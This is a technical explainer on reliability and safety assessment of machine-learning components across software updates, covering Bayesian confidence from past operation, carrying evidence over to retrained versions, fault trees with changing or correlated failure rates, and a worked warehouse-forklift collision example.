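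A small invented example shows why. An assessor thinks there are three possibilities and wants to know whether the new version's pfd is below 0.0001:

- Both versions are good, with a pfd of 0.00001 (85%).
- The old version is perfect, but the new one is bad, with a pfd of 0.001 (5%).
- Both versions are bad, with a pfd of 0.001 (10%).

The assessor is thus 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. As the old version handles more demands without a failure, the probabilities change as follows:

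| Clean demands on the old version | Both good | Old perfect, new bad | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| 500,000 | 10% | 90% | 0% |

The first 10,000 demands help because they rule out the possibility that both versions are bad. Later demands mainly help to distinguish a good old version from a perfect one. The assessor thinks the update could have done harm only if the old version was perfect, so stronger evidence that it was perfect raises the assessor's probability that the update did harm.

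This could happen when engineers retrain a model from scratch. If training results vary by chance and the old version was unusually lucky, its replacement will probably be closer to average, so a superb record for the old version is a reason to expect the new one to be worse.

### Unconditional improvement

The problem disappears if the assessor can justify a stronger belief: that the new version is no worse than the old one with probability φ, whatever the old version's true probability of failure on demand (pfd). Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) call this "unconditional improvement" in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. Under this belief, learning that the old version was excellent doesn't increase doubt about the update.

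As the old version's clean record grows without limit, the assessor becomes sure that it met the target ε. In the worst case, the new version just meets the target too, with probability φ, or is just worse than the required bound p. After n clean demands on the new version, the confidence that its pfd is no higher than p is

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the earlier formula with φ in place of θ. With the old record, the assessor can use confidence that the update did no harm instead of confidence that the new version meets the target, and the first is often higher.

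With φ = 0.95, ε = 0.00001 and p = 0.0001, the numerator after 10,000 clean demands on the new version is 0.95 × 0.905 = 0.860. The other term in the denominator is 0.05 × 0.368 = 0.018, so the confidence is 0.860 / 0.878, or about 98%. Without the old record, an assessor who started 80% sure that the new version met the target would reach only 91%. In this example, an unlimited clean record on the old version adds as much confidence as about 17,300 clean demands on the new one.

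The result depends heavily on φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that if a regulator asks for 95% confidence and accepts φ = 0.95, the formula allows the company to release the new version without operational testing. An investigator who finds this argument in a safety case should therefore ask where φ came from.

### Does retraining qualify?

Their main example of unconditional improvement is a system that gains an independent safety channel, such as a monitor that can apply the brakes but can't stop the original system from applying them. Every situation in which the new system fails to brake is then one in which the old system failed too. The pfd can't rise, whatever it was before, unless the designers have made a mistake. (The monitor's own failure probability may still change as the main system changes.)

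Some changes to a learned component have the same property. If engineers lower the confidence that a detector needs before it reports an obstacle, and leave the weights alone, it will report everything it reported before and some things it used to miss. Misses therefore can't become more common, whatever the operating conditions, as long as the surrounding code can handle the extra detections. False alarms will probably become more common, so the argument works for the basic event of a missed obstacle but not for that of a false alarm.

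A retrained network doesn't have this property, because it can fail on cases that the old version handled correctly, as in the earlier paired test. Even a clear fall in the average error rate doesn't show that the rare failures that cause accidents became less common.

A company could instead try to justify φ from its history of updates. To support φ = 0.95 with 95% confidence, it would need 59 consecutive comparable updates that did no harm, and tests good enough to have detected any harm. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified this kind of belief. For ordinary bug fixes, they suggest c = 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. With an old pfd of 0.001, the worst-case mean is then 0.5 before any testing.

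Doubt also accumulates with each update. If each of ten independent updates has a 95% chance of doing no harm, the chance that none of them did harm is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. To be 95% confident that none did, the company would need 99.5% confidence in each one. The tenth version could still be better than the original, because a good update can make up for a bad one, but the company can't show this by multiplying its confidence in each update.

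The updates may not be independent. If engineers approve every update with the same test set, a gap in that set can hide the same kind of harm each time. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which discusses robots that repeatedly update themselves, warns that a safety bound for one round of updating does not guarantee safety over the robot's lifetime. It recommends using fresh test data or correcting for the reuse of old data.

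### Bootstrapping confidence during a rollout

A company may be able to release a version without first proving that it is safe for its whole life. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask how long a fleet can continue before the risk of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. Each period without an accident then justifies a longer one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a similar idea for aircraft, in which regulators need confidence only in the first six months with a small fleet, then in the next six months with a larger one.

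The assessor starts with some confidence that the pfd is zero, or low enough to make no practical difference over the period considered. The worst-case risk then depends on the ratio of future to past exposure. For example, 80% initial confidence is enough to give a 90% chance that the fleet will have no accident over its next stretch of driving, even if that stretch is three times as long as all its driving so far.

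Bishop and colleagues apply this to a test fleet. After one car has driven for a month without an accident, three cars can drive for the next month. Once the fleet has nine cars and has driven 13 car-months without an accident, it can drive another 39 car-months, which takes nine cars 4.3 months.

If a company adds cars at a constant rate, total exposure grows with the square of time, which shortens the period it can justify. Let k be the permitted ratio of future to past exposure, t the time since production began and h the further time the fleet can run. Then

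(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

For k = 3, h equals t, so a year without accidents justifies one more year instead of three.

The calculation assumes that the pfd stays the same, so for consumer cars it applies only between updates. If an update resets the record, the company is back to its initial 80% confidence. One answer is to introduce each update gradually. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and installs an update on ten of them for ten days. With k = 3, it can then move to 30, 120 and 480 cars for ten days each, and to the whole fleet after 40 days. A company that released an update every month would never reach the whole fleet this way.

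Bishop and colleagues suggest that the old record could still help if the company can show that its changes don't reduce safety. They also warn that repairs to machine learning systems might make the pfd rise and fall without clear improvement. Their method suits early operation, when an acceptably safe fleet should have no accidents, because a single accident would destroy all confidence.

### After a failure

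Most of these results assume that no failures have occurred, but an accident investigator starts with one. Under the simplest conservative priors, a single failure can reduce the worst-case confidence to zero. An assessor who has said only that the pfd is probably below 0.00001 has allowed for it to be exactly zero. A component with a pfd of zero cannot fail, so the failure rules out this favourable case and leaves only the bad ones. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the assessor also needs evidence that the component is very reliable but not perfect.

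They also discuss an older result about software that fails during an acceptance test. Developers may fix the fault, discard the record and start again. It is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing, even though starting again looks stricter. With a uniform prior, one of their reliability requirements takes 4,602 failure-free demands, or 9,229 demands in total if one of them fails. If the failure comes on demand 1,000 and the developers start again, they finish after only 5,602 demands in total.

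Recording the type of failure can also change the assessment. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, compared records that separate misses from false alarms with records that only count failures. When there were no failures, this made no difference. After one failure, using only the count could make it seem that confidence would recover after a thousandth of the failure-free operation needed with the detailed record. They say their results apply only between significant updates.

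*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related method for language models, with ranges of probabilities instead of single values. Conservative Bayesian inference could also work for these models, since it needs only counts of demands and failures, but many of their errors are common enough to measure directly. It would be more useful for rare failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. The user would also have to know that the supplier had not changed the configuration during the failure-free run.

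### Full, discounted or no carry-over

Recent work explores giving old evidence partial weight instead of keeping or discarding all of it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a car that moves from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones, or 12%. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 from 84% to 90%, and a longer winter record would add little. They keep the software fixed and leave updates to future work, so the 12% figure is not a standard weight for evidence carried over to a new version.

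*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls for methods that identify which evidence still applies after a change such as retraining. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise advises keeping evidence as long as its assumptions hold.

For an investigator, the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the incident version handled 1,000 demands and failed once, in the incident itself, while the previous version handled 50,000 without a failure:

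| Carry-over | Old demands counted | Estimated pfd | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50,000 | 1 in 51,000 | The update could not have affected this type of failure, or could only have made it rarer |
| Discounted, here to a tenth | 5,000 | 1 in 6,000 | The component changed, but paired tests show no increase in this type of failure |
| None | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | A full retraining, a new underlying model, or no reliable comparison of the versions |

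If no evidence is carried over from the earlier version, the 95% range runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. All the estimates are probably somewhat high, because nobody would have investigated this version if it had not failed.

The investigator can choose between the options as follows:

1. Run the same stored inputs through both versions and compare the outputs, which requires no labels. If 30,000 representative inputs all give the same output, the versions differ on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs with 95% confidence, so the pfd can't have risen by more than that. This limit is still five times the full carry-over estimate, so full carry-over also needs a technical reason why the update could not matter.
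2. If some outputs differ, label those inputs. They include every case that the update fixed or broke. Count the cases that belong to this branch of the fault tree, and reject carry-over of the clean record if the update broke more of them than it fixed.
3. If the old version has enough field failures for a rate of its own, adjust that rate instead of discounting the record. For example, if it failed once in 10,000 demands and the new version makes a fifth fewer errors of the same type in a paired test, the estimate is one in 12,500.
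4. Otherwise, choose the discount before calculating the result, and show how the answer changes with other discounts. No general formula gives the right one for a retrained model. Salako and colleagues call picking assumptions for their favourable results "an unethical and dangerous practice".
5. Keep the old version's failures at full weight unless replay shows that the update fixed them. A discount that shrinks the failures along with the successes can hide a known weakness.
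6. If several updates separate the two versions and the old one no longer runs, use no carry-over unless there is good evidence for every update in between.

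## Computing a fault tree when the rates change

Once the investigator has a failure rate for each version, the calculation for a single component is short. Combining several components takes more care because the same update or weather can affect more than one of them.

### One component over several versions

Suppose a component fails at rate λ₁ for a time t₁ and then at rate λ₂ for a time t₂. It survives the first period with probability exp(−λ₁t₁) and the second with probability exp(−λ₂t₂). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so over successive versions the probability of at least one failure is

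P = 1 − exp(−(λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + …))

MathPages' *Probabilities with Variable Failure Rates* makes the periods shorter and shorter until the sum becomes an integral, which gives the general formula:

P = 1 − exp(−∫λ(t)dt)

The sum, or the integral, is the expected number of failures if the component goes back into service after each one. Here is an example with three versions over 60 days:

| Version | Hours | Failures per hour | Expected failures |
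|---|---|---|---|
| First | 720 | 0.0001 | 0.072 |
| Second | 240 | 0.001 | 0.240 |
| Third | 480 | 0.00005 | 0.024 |
| Total | 1,440 | | 0.336 |

The failure probability is 1 − exp(−0.336), or 0.285. The second version ran for a sixth of the time but accounts for 71% of the expected failures. An analyst who applied the third version's rate to all 1,440 hours would get 0.07, about a quarter of the correct value.

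The same calculation applies to drift. If the rate rises steadily from 0.0001 to 0.0003 an hour over 1,000 hours, the expected number of failures is the average rate of 0.0002 times 1,000 hours, or 0.2, and the failure probability is 18%. For a component that works on demand, the analyst multiplies each version's pfd by its number of demands and adds the products.

Many risk models use simulation instead of a formula. They draw a random failure time for each part and jump from one event to the next. Otani, Christian and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Methods for Cyclical and Coupled Systems with Changing Failure Rates*, distinguish two ways to handle a change of rate in these simulations. If someone has replaced the part, the program should draw a new failure time ("resample"). If the same part is still running under new conditions, it should modify the time already drawn ("adjust").

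One way to picture the adjustment is to give each part a random threshold, which averages 1, and let the part fail when its accumulated expected failures reach that threshold. Suppose the component in the table draws a threshold of 0.3. At the first version's rate, it would last 3,000 hours. It accumulates 0.072 expected failures in its first 720 hours, and the remaining 0.228 takes only 228 hours at the second version's rate, so it fails after 948 hours. The program has to keep the original threshold, because drawing a new one and still subtracting the 0.072 would count the first 720 hours twice.

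In a test by Otani and colleagues with a constant rate of 0.01 failures a day, resampling at every daily peak in production cut the average time to failure from 91 days to under 12. This is strange because, at a constant rate, a part's chance of failing on a given day doesn't depend on how long it has already run, so a new draw that fully replaced the old one would make no difference. The simulation may have counted some exposure more than once. Anyone who models software updates in such a program can check for this error by entering a series of updates that change nothing and seeing whether the result changes.

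### AND gates and shared conditions

The number analysts usually assign to a learned component is an average over conditions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the probability of misclassifying a random input, with an operational profile describing how often each kind of input occurs. Such an average is good enough for a basic event on its own or under an OR gate, where small probabilities add, but it can be badly wrong under an AND gate.

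Suppose a car has a primary obstacle detector and a backup, and that it meets 10% of its obstacles in fog:

| | Clear (90%) | Fog (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary fails | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.00109 |
| Backup fails | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0109 |
| Both fail | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Multiplying the two averages gives about 0.000012, but the true probability that both fail is about 0.0001, more than eight times as high. Nearly all of it comes from fog, where both detectors are a hundred times worse. In general, for failure probabilities p and q that vary with conditions,

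average of pq = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q

The covariance is positive when the two components' failure rates tend to be high at the same time and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

Updates produce the same effect. Suppose each of two components has a pfd of 0.01 for half the year, because of a bad version, and 0.0001 for the other half. If the bad versions run at the same time, both components fail on about one demand in 20,000. If they never overlap, both fail on one demand in a million. The product of the averages is one in 39,000 either way, so to compute the gate, the analyst needs to know when each bad version was running as well as the two suppliers' average failure rates.

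The solution is to compute the whole tree separately for each combination of versions and conditions, and only then take the average, weighted by exposure:

P(top event) = Σ w_c P(top event | c)

where w_c is the share of exposure with combination c. Five combinations of versions and four kinds of weather make 20 calculations, but the diagram stays the same and only the numbers change. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) keeps failure rates as symbols for this reason, so that a changed rate needs new values and not a new tree. If the accident happened in fog, the investigator can skip the average and use the fog column, where the probability that both fail is 0.001.

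Splitting by condition works only if the components fail independently within each condition. A condition such as "fog" may still be too broad, since thick fog could blind both detectors while thin fog affects neither.

### Twelve images of the same sign

The same problem can occur inside a single basic event. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The fault tree allows the system to miss two signs in 10,000.

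Including this event in the tree departed from aviation practice, which assigns failure probabilities to hardware and relies on a strict development process for software.

To find out how good the network has to be, Pai treats the 12 images as independent trials with the same miss probability. The system fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. With a miss probability of 0.1 per image, this happens for about one sign in 20,000, which is good enough.

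But successive images of the same sign are far from independent. Suppose the network misses 5% of images in clear weather and 55% in fog, and fog again makes up 10% of exposure. The average is still 10%, so the network meets the requirement for single images. In clear weather the system almost never misses a sign, but in fog it misses 53% of them. Overall it misses one sign in 19, about 260 times the limit.

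Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and assumes independence only to set requirements. A test of whether a finished system meets those requirements has to use realistic sequences of images. Pai also warns that drift can change the miss probability.

### When a better controller makes the car less safe

Fog is an external condition that affects two components. An update to one component can also change how well another performs, as Zhao and colleagues pointed out. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this in a driving simulator.

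A neural network drove the simulated car. The researchers saved it at five successive stages of training, called C1 to C5. They paired each version with the same safety monitor, a fixed, conventional program that used laser measurements (LiDAR) to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking.

They tested each version on 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. First the network drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed each crash with the monitor switched on for the last two seconds before impact, to see whether it would have prevented the collision. They called the share of crashes prevented the monitor's coverage. The table shows the results for two of the four traffic levels, with crashes per kilometre:

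| Version | Normal traffic: without monitor | Coverage | With monitor | Twice the vehicles: without monitor | Coverage | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

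From C1 to C2, the network improved and the monitor's coverage stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the whole car became safer. From C2 to C5, the network improved again but coverage fell sharply. With twice the vehicles, C5 on its own crashed 26% less often than C2, yet with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. Averaged over the four traffic levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. Combining C5's own crash rate with the coverage measured on C2 would have given a prediction of 0.107, 39% too low.

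The fall in coverage is clearer than the rise in crashes. Each version had at most 600 crashes at each traffic level, so the margin of error for the change at any one level is at least 20%, and the 4% rise in normal traffic could easily be due to chance. The average rise of 13% has a margin of at least 10 percentage points. The researchers also trained only one network, and even its best version crashed every few kilometres. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur and do not claim to know how common it is in real cars. Their set-up also favoured the monitor, because the monitor could not cause crashes, for example by braking so hard that another car hit it from behind.

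In a fault tree, the effect could look like this (with invented numbers):

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Perception misses the obstacle | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Monitor fails, given a miss | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Collision | 0.0001 | 0.00012 |

Out of a million obstacles, the old version misses 1,000 and the monitor catches 900 of them, leaving 100 collisions. The new version misses 400, but the monitor catches only 280 of them, leaving 120 collisions.

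Removing easy cases can't by itself explain the rise in collisions. If the update had only fixed misses, every remaining collision would also have happened with the old version, and the total could not have risen. At least 20 of the 120 collisions must therefore be new misses that the monitor also fails to catch. These are the cases to look for in a paired test of the two versions. An update that causes none of them cannot make this branch of the tree worse on the tested inputs.

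Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the controller and monitor together after every update, which is much more work than testing them separately. Replay can reduce the work, because only the new version's misses need to go through the monitor. If the monitor fails on 30 of 100 misses, the engineers would know its failure probability on misses to within about nine percentage points.

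### Fault trees that follow the system over time

The calculations so far use an ordinary fault tree with a different number for each period. This is enough when the dates of the changes are known, as they usually are after an accident. Other methods help when the order of failures matters or the tree must be kept up to date while the system runs.

The simplest extension is a time-dependent basic event, whose failure rate is a function of time instead of a single number. Spacecraft engineers use something similar when a part has different failure rates during launch, orbit and re-entry. For a learned component, the phases would be its versions, and the analyst needs a start date, an end date and a failure rate for each version.

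A dynamic fault tree adds gates that depend on the order of events. Suppose a switch is meant to hand control to a backup computer when the main one fails. The system goes down if the switch fails before the main computer does, but a switch failure after the handover does no harm. An ordinary AND gate counts both orders as system failures. When the two parts have equal, low failure rates, each order is about equally likely, so the AND gate gives roughly twice the right probability.

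In a dynamic model, one failure can also change the rate of another. Otani and colleagues model the computer that runs a small nuclear power unit, whose failure rate rises from 0.001 to 0.005 an hour if the room's cooling fails. Over 200 hours, the computer's failure probability is 18% if the cooling works throughout and 45% if it fails halfway. The time of a cooling failure isn't known in advance, so the model has to average over every possible time. If we assume, for illustration, that the cooling fails at a rate of 0.001 an hour, the computer's failure probability is 23%. An investigator who knows from the logs when the cooling failed can use the stepwise formula instead.

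The drawback of dynamic trees is that they usually need a model of every state the system can be in, and 20 parts that each either work or don't can be in about a million combinations. Aslansefat proposes solving such trees in smaller pieces, one level at a time.

A run-time fault tree takes in new data while the system operates. *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for a drone that inspects power lines. The tree has an added layer of "symptoms" below the basic events. These are things that sensors can measure, such as battery level and processor temperature. Every second, the program used the latest readings to recalculate the probability that the drone would fail, and it could recommend an emergency landing if that probability was too high.

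The processor is an example of how a symptom, in this case temperature, changes a failure rate. The researchers set its average time to failure at 1,000 hours at 29°C and used a standard formula for how heat speeds up failure. At 60°C, the formula gives about 340 hours, so the failure rate almost triples.

The drone also used a neural network to find power poles, but the experiment did not monitor the network's errors. Hardware is easier because engineers have equations that link temperature or charge to failure. Aizpurua, Catterson and colleagues argue in *Improved Dynamic Dependability Assessment through Integration with Prognostics* that average failure data make estimates for a whole system outdated, and they update a dynamic model of a power plant from measurements of its equipment. Their method needs either an equation for how each part degrades or records of similar parts that ran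 until they failed, and a learned component that doesn't wear out has neither.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* uses SafeML as a substitute. In a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles, a neural network reads speed-limit signs while SafeML checks whether each image resembles the training images. Both results go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that a program updates as evidence arrives. The Bayesian network also includes the distance to the vehicle ahead and sensor quality. If SafeML flags the image as unfamiliar, the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

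A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause such as fog directly. In the earlier example, the probability that both detectors fail is 1 in 10,000 when the weather is unknown. It rises to 1 in 1,000 given fog and falls to 1 in 10 million given clear air. But someone has to supply the failure probabilities for each kind of weather, and SafeML's flag shows only that an image is unusual, not how often the neural network misreads such images.

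| Method | What it adds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Time-dependent basic events | A different failure rate for each version or phase | Dates, and a rate for each period |
| Dynamic fault tree | The order of failures, and failures that change other rates | A model of the system's states, which can become very large |
| Run-time fault tree | Estimates that follow the condition of this particular system | Sensors, and a known link from each reading to a failure rate |
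| Bayesian network with an input monitor | Shared causes, and warnings about unfamiliar inputs | Error rates for each condition, with and without a warning |

An investigator may find the stored readings from a run-time system more useful than the probabilities it calculated. The readings can show fog or an overheating sensor, but the probabilities may be based on failure rates for a version that the company had already replaced.

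### A complete example

Suppose a self-driving forklift hits a pallet that someone left in a warehouse aisle. The software had changed from version 2.0 to version 2.1 twenty days earlier. All the numbers in this example are invented. The tree is:

```
Forklift hits pallet                                 (top event)
└─ OR
   ├─ AND
   │  ├─ Perception misses the pallet                (basic event)
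   │  └─ Emergency brake does not act                (basic event)
   └─ Forklift detects the pallet but cannot stop    (basic event)
```

The investigator begins with the exposure table. Some aisles are dimly lit, and both the perception software and the emergency brake rely on cameras, so the table separates them:

| Version | Days | Pallets met in lit aisles | Pallets met in dim aisles |
|---|---|---|---|
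| 2.0 | 40 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 2.1 | 20 | 900 | 100 |

Both versions met 10% of their pallets in dim aisles. The exposure is too small to measure rare failures directly, so the engineers run both versions on the same 50,000 recorded pallets from several similar warehouses. For every miss, they simulate whether the emergency brake would have acted:

| | 2.0, lit | 2.0, dim | 2.1, lit | 2.1, dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
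| Pallets tested | 40,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Missed, and the brake did not act | 2 | 4 | 1 | 20 |

When 10% of pallets are in dim aisles, version 2.1 has the lower overall miss rate, 0.085% compared with 0.11%. But it misses twice as many pallets in dim aisles, and the brake fails on half of those misses instead of a fifth.

The remaining basic event is that the forklift detects a pallet but fails to stop in time. Maintenance records for forklifts of this type show that this happened ten times in 100,000, because of worn brakes or wet floors. The investigator uses this figure for both versions and both kinds of aisle.

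For version 2.1, the AND gate gives 1/40,000 in lit aisles and 20/10,000 in dim ones. Weighting these by exposure and adding the stopping failures gives the top event:

0.9 × 1/40,000 + 0.1 × 20/10,000 + 10/100,000 = 0.00032

The table shows the result for each version, in collisions per 10,000 pallets:

| Cause | Version 2.0 | Share | Version 2.1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in a lit aisle, brake did not act | 0.45 | 24% | 0.23 | 7% |
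| Missed in a dim aisle, brake did not act | 0.40 | 22% | 2.00 | 62% |
| Detected, but could not stop | 1.00 | 54% | 1.00 | 31% |
| Total | 1.85 | | 3.23 | |
| 95% range for the total | 1.0 to 2.9 | | 2.2 to 4.5 | |

The main result should use version 2.1, which was running at the time. Comparing it with the result for version 2.0 shows whether the update raised the risk.

An analyst who put averages into the AND gate would have missed almost all of the change. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average brake failure probability and then adding the stopping failures gives 1.7 collisions per 10,000 pallets for version 2.0 and 1.8 for version 2.1.

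The ranges reflect the small number of failures behind each estimate. They overlap, but the update probably did make collisions more common, since the 95% range for the increase is about 0.15 to 2.6 collisions per 10,000 pallets. Much of the uncertainty in both totals comes from the same ten stopping failures, and it cancels when the investigator subtracts one total from the other. For the same reason, a simulation of the tree should draw a shared number once and use it for both versions. None of these ranges allows for errors in the brake simulation or for differences between the test recordings and this warehouse.

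The shares in the table are one of the importance measures that Stamatelatos and colleagues describe for ranking the causes in a fault tree. Under version 2.0, the most important cause is the forklift's inability to stop. The other two are too close to rank, since their shares are based on only two and four failures. Under version 2.1, misses in dim aisles are the most important cause by a wide margin.

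Over the whole 60 days, the expected number of collisions is 2,000 × 0.000185 + 1,000 × 0.00032, or about 0.69, which gives a 50% chance of at least one. Using the version 2.0 figure throughout would give 43%, and using the version 2.1 figure would give 62%. The difference between versions is larger if the investigator knows that the accident happened in a dim aisle. For a pallet there, the collision probability is 1 in 2,000 with version 2.0 and about 1 in 480 with version 2.1.

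The choice of version also affects what the warehouse should repair. If better lighting made the dim aisles as safe as the lit ones, collisions would fall by 61% with version 2.1 but only 19% with version 2.0. With version 2.0, better brakes and drier floors could prevent up to 54% of collisions.
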